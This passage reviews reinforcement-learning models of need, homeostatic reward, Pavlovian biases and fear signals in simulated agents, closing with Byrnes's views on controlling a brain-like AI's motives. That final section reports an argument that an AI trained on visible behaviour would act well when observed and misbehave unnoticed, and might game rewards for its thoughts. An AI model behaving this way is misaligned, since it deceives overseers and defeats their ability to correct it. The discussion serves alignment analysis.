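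In one simulation of the design, an agent moved at random for 1,000 steps around a six-by-six grid containing three objects, each with its own kind of reward. With the three rewards weighted equally, the agent's values matched those of a standard learner. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, it immediately had a suitable new set of values.

In a longer task, only one object was valuable at any time, and the valuable object changed every so often. A standard learner had to start again after each change. The agent with separate predictions adapted much faster and did about as well as an agent using a successor representation, which records how often each place is likely to follow every other place. With 36 squares and three rewards, the separate predictions required 108 stored numbers, compared with 1,296 for the successor representation.

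Both agents still needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned imprecise values from limited experience. A more basic reason is that each prediction depends on the agent continuing to behave as it did during learning.

Suppose a hungry agent can enter two rooms. The first has food on the left and a full bottle of water on the right, and the second has only a fifth as much water. The agent drinks from the bottle once, early on, and then always turns left for the food, so its prediction of water in the first room falls towards zero. When it becomes thirsty, it chooses the second room, although a planner that remembered the bottle would choose the first. Changing the weights only re-evaluates the agent's old behaviour, which may be much worse than the best it could do.

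Millidge and colleagues also simulated Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment. Their agent began to approach the salt lever as soon as the agent was depleted of salt, while a standard learner kept avoiding the lever. However, they assumed that animals have a hard-wired channel that predicts salt, and they scaled the agent's values to match the rats' behaviour. The simulation shows that the design can produce the switch from avoidance to approach, but this result was expected given those choices.

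The assumption matters to engineers because they have to choose the list of rewards before training. An agent that predicted only food and water could not respond to a lack of salt, however much salt it had encountered. If a single weight on salt changes sign, the saltiest solution goes from worst to best, but salt-depleted rats still preferred a moderate one. A separate prediction of the harm from too much salt, as in Smith and Read's account, could correct this.

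Designers must also choose how much an agent learns about a reward it doesn't currently need. An agent is most flexible if it learns about every reward all the time, but animals may not do this. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which fish that first met a stimulus when hungry later chose it more often than fish that first met it when full. So they also describe a version in which need multiplies the prediction error. In that version, an agent with no need for salt would learn nothing about it and could not make the instant switch.

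The evidence that brains use separate predictions is limited. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw signals for juice and banana. In seven neurons, the response depended reliably on which reward the signal predicted. Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two prediction errors, but a simulated network could still learn the right values from mixed errors.

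### Reward as a return to balance

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that most theories of reinforcement learning do not explain where the reward comes from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. They describe the body by a set of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level called a set point. Drive measures how far the body is from all its set points together, and reward is the fall in drive that an outcome produces:

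drive = *m*th root of the sum of (distance from each set point)ⁿ

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, and only one quantity is out of balance, drive is the square of that quantity's distance from its set point. A pellet that supplies one unit of energy to an animal four units short reduces drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. The same pellet gives a reward of 1 to an animal one unit short, and −1 to an animal already at its set point, because it pushes the body past that point.

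A dose of salt can change from bad to good in the same way. Three units of sodium are worth −9 to a body that has enough and +9 to one that is three units short. The theory also implies that one need lowers the value of satisfying another. If the animal that is four units short of energy is also four units short of water, the pellet is worth about 4.3 instead of 7. In Hull's theory, by contrast, hunger and thirst added together into a drive that strengthened every habit.

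Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the body starts and ends. Suppose an agent is four units short of energy and can correct this immediately, for a reward of 16. It could instead let the shortage grow to ten units, for a reward of −84, and then correct it, for a reward of 100. Both routes total 16, although the larger shortage may kill the agent. If rewards on the second step are multiplied by 0.9, the direct route is still worth 16 but the detour is worth only 6.

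Whether a change of need affects behaviour at once depends on the agent's learning method, not on this definition of reward. Keramati and Gutkin describe one agent that learns a value for each action in each bodily state, and acknowledge that it must have been in a state to learn what an action is worth there. They also describe an agent that predicts what an action will produce and calculates how far that would reduce its present drive, so it could revalue the action immediately when its needs change. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to how the brain might use the state of the body to adjust values it has already learned. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to feeding over longer periods.

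An agent also has to prepare for needs it does not yet have. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue then came without alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the κ model cannot explain this, because the body is still in balance when the cue appears, so the animal would have no motivation to respond.

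An agent that predicts each kind of reward separately, and weights those predictions by its present needs, has the same weakness. A robot with a full battery would give no weight to a charger, even if its next job would take it far from any other charger. To avoid this, it would have to predict its future needs as well as its future rewards.

Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals use taste and smell to estimate what food will do for them, because waiting for digestion would make learning too slow. The estimate can be wrong: animals work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. A robot that judged whether it was charging by whether it was touching a charger could make a similar mistake and stay on a broken one. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a bonus to the reward that does not depend on need. With a bonus of 3 in the example above, a pellet is still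 worth +2 to an animal at its set point and becomes worthless only when the animal is one unit past it. In their simulations, such food also kept the agent above its set point.

### Giving an agent a Pavlovian component

*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers have mostly ignored Pavlovian learning or merged it with instrumental learning, and proposes keeping the two separate. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) then tests a fuller version of this approach in a simulated search.

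Four agents, which could represent drones, searched a floor plan of 24 by 36 one-metre squares for a hidden radio beacon. They succeeded when they located it to within half a metre. Gates, such as doorways, served as cues that predicted a clearer signal from the beacon, while areas without GPS were cues that predicted the agents would lose track of their own positions.

The agents learned an instrumental value for each move in each position and a Pavlovian value, V, for the position itself. They chose moves by this score:

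score for a move = instrumental value + β × Pavlovian push

The push was +|V| for a move into a gate from a place without a clear line to the beacon, −|V| for a move into an area without GPS, and 0 for any other move. Shan and colleagues set β to 1. They point out that adding the same push to every move would have no effect, because the probability of choosing a move depends only on differences between scores.

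One study compared agents with and without the push, and with and without a planner that rehearsed remembered moves. Agents with a planner gave more weight to whichever system had recently made fewer errors. If 80 of the planner's last 100 predictions and 60 of the other system's had been close to correct, the planner would get about 73% of the weight.

| Agent | Pavlovian push | Planner |
|---|---|---|
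| Instrumental only | No | No |
| Instrumental with push | Yes | No |
| Instrumental with planner | No | Yes |
| Full version | Yes | Yes |

Shan and colleagues trained the agents for 1,200 episodes of up to 800 steps each and averaged the learning curves over 40 runs. The full version settled fastest, after about 200 episodes, and became competent much earlier than the purely instrumental agent. At the end of training, agents with a planner but no push still skirted the area without GPS, while the full version turned away well before reaching it. The full version also relied less on its planner, apparently because the push kept it out of places where its learned values were unreliable.

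Shan and colleagues obtained these results entirely in simulation and leave tests on physical machines to future work. They also built in much of what a Pavlovian learner would have to discover. They assumed that the agents already had a radio map and knew what each cue predicted, and they set the rewards by hand, at +8 for gates and −8 for areas without GPS. The Pavlovian push depends on knowing which moves lead to these places. The purely instrumental agent did not use that knowledge to choose its moves, so part of the improvement may come from the map. A fairer comparison would let the instrumental agent use the map too, for example to set its starting values.

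The agents also had a form of need, which grew as their batteries ran down and time passed:

need = 0.4 × share of battery used + 0.4 × share of time used

Shan and colleagues subtracted 0.6 times this need from the reward at every step and made the agents' choices less random as the need grew. With an empty battery and no time left, the reward at each step would be 0.48 lower. These changes helped every version learn faster but did not make any particular place more attractive. Need used this way resembles Hull's general drive more than salt appetite, so the experiment does not test whether the agents could revalue a cue when their needs changed.

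Their Pavlovian component would probably handle such a change badly. Guidi and colleagues list rapid adjustment to an outcome's new value as a feature of Pavlovian responses in people and animals. But in Shan and colleagues' equation, the type of place determines the direction of the push, and V determines only its strength. If gates became dangerous and V became strongly negative, the push towards them would grow.

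The planner would not solve this problem immediately, because it uses Dyna-Q, a method that stores the reward that followed each move as a number. After a change of need, it would keep replaying the old reward until the agent made the move again and replaced that number. A planner can therefore have an accurate model of where its moves lead and still need new experience to update the value of a destination.

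### Fear, and the cost of a bias

A built-in bias is most useful when mistakes are too harmful to learn from. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to stay near its set point by trial and error. It started 30 units away, moved one unit at a time, and never got more than 40 units away in a million steps, because it usually turned back and learned from small deviations before it could reach large ones. That protection depends on small steps, so it would not help an agent that could die from a single action.

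Several designs therefore add a signal for fear or pain. Shan and colleagues describe MaxPain, an algorithm from 2017 that learns about rewards and punishments separately and explores more cautiously as a result. A later version discounts the two at different rates and adjusts their relative weight. Shan and colleagues also describe PAL, an algorithm in which a Pavlovian fear signal biases the agent's actions by an amount that depends on uncertainty.

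*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) addresses situations that end an agent's run without usefully describing what went wrong. A memory module produces a fear signal that acts as a negative reward, and the agent learned to avoid these situations from only a few examples. However, the amount of fear needs careful adjustment. The paper likens the behaviour of agents with a low fear threshold to generalised anxiety disorder.

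None of these results measures what happens when the Pavlovian bias opposes the action that now earns the reward. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that Pavlovian biases can make choices worse, but in their task the bias always pushed in a helpful direction. In a hypothetical example, someone installs a charger in an area without GPS, and a robot learns that entering is worth 6 and waiting outside is worth 2. Under a softmax choice rule with a temperature of 1, the robot would enter 98% of the time. A Pavlovian bias of −8 would lower the score for entering to −2, and the robot would enter only 2% of the time.

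This robot has learned the better action but still does the other, much like the pigeons that lost grain by pecking a lit key and the people who pressed for money when they should have done nothing. Avoidance creates a further problem, because a robot that rarely enters an area has few chances to learn that the danger has gone. A designer could weaken the Pavlovian push as evidence about an action accumulates, much as Dorfman and Gershman think the brain does, or let the robot's current needs determine the push's direction. To test these changes, the designer could train agents like Shan and colleagues' in the usual way, move something they need into the area without GPS, and measure how long each version takes to go in.

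### Controlling the motives of a brain-like AI

On Byrnes's theory, people trying to control the motives of an AI that learned like a brain would be limited in much the same way as the genome. They could write a reward function before training, but the AI would form its concepts of a person or of honesty only during training. A fixed rule about people or honesty would therefore have to work through something the AI had learned to predict, just as the innate response to salt works through a learned prediction.

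In experiments on incentive learning, Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats did not favour the action for sugar water. Byrnes thinks this was because nothing connected what they had learned about the sugar water to their innate response to drinking. If an AI had a similar gap, changing its reward function after training might change its response to imminent events but not its longer plans. People could wrongly conclude from its immediate reactions that the change had corrected its motives.

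In later writing, Byrnes distinguishes reward functions that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour from those that also depend on its thoughts. He argues that the first kind would eventually lead a capable AI to behave well when observed while looking for chances to misbehave unnoticed, because people can punish only the misbehaviour they detect. The innate response to salt is closer to the second kind, because it depends on what the rat expects.

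An AI rewarded for certain thoughts might learn to produce them without the behaviour its designers intended. People do something similar when they learn to cry on demand, which Byrnes notes they can do by deliberately triggering the predictions that normally make them cry. The designers would also need a reliable way to tell what the AI was thinking.

The argument also depends on how closely future AI resembles Byrnes's picture of the brain, and the experiments on needs do not establish that picture. Byrnes considers such experiments an indirect way to study the brain, and prefers evidence from tracing connections between neurons or from stimulating and damaging them. An AI that planned with an explicit reward function would not need to re-experience an outcome before changing its plans. Its designers would still have to specify the right reward, but they would have less reason to worry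 that a correction would fail to change its actions.

An immediate response to a changed need is not always safer. If a faulty sensor reported an empty battery, a robot that weighted its predictions by present need would immediately abandon its work and head for the charger. A robot that had to learn from the results of charging would respond more slowly to a real shortage, but a false reading would be less likely to mislead it.
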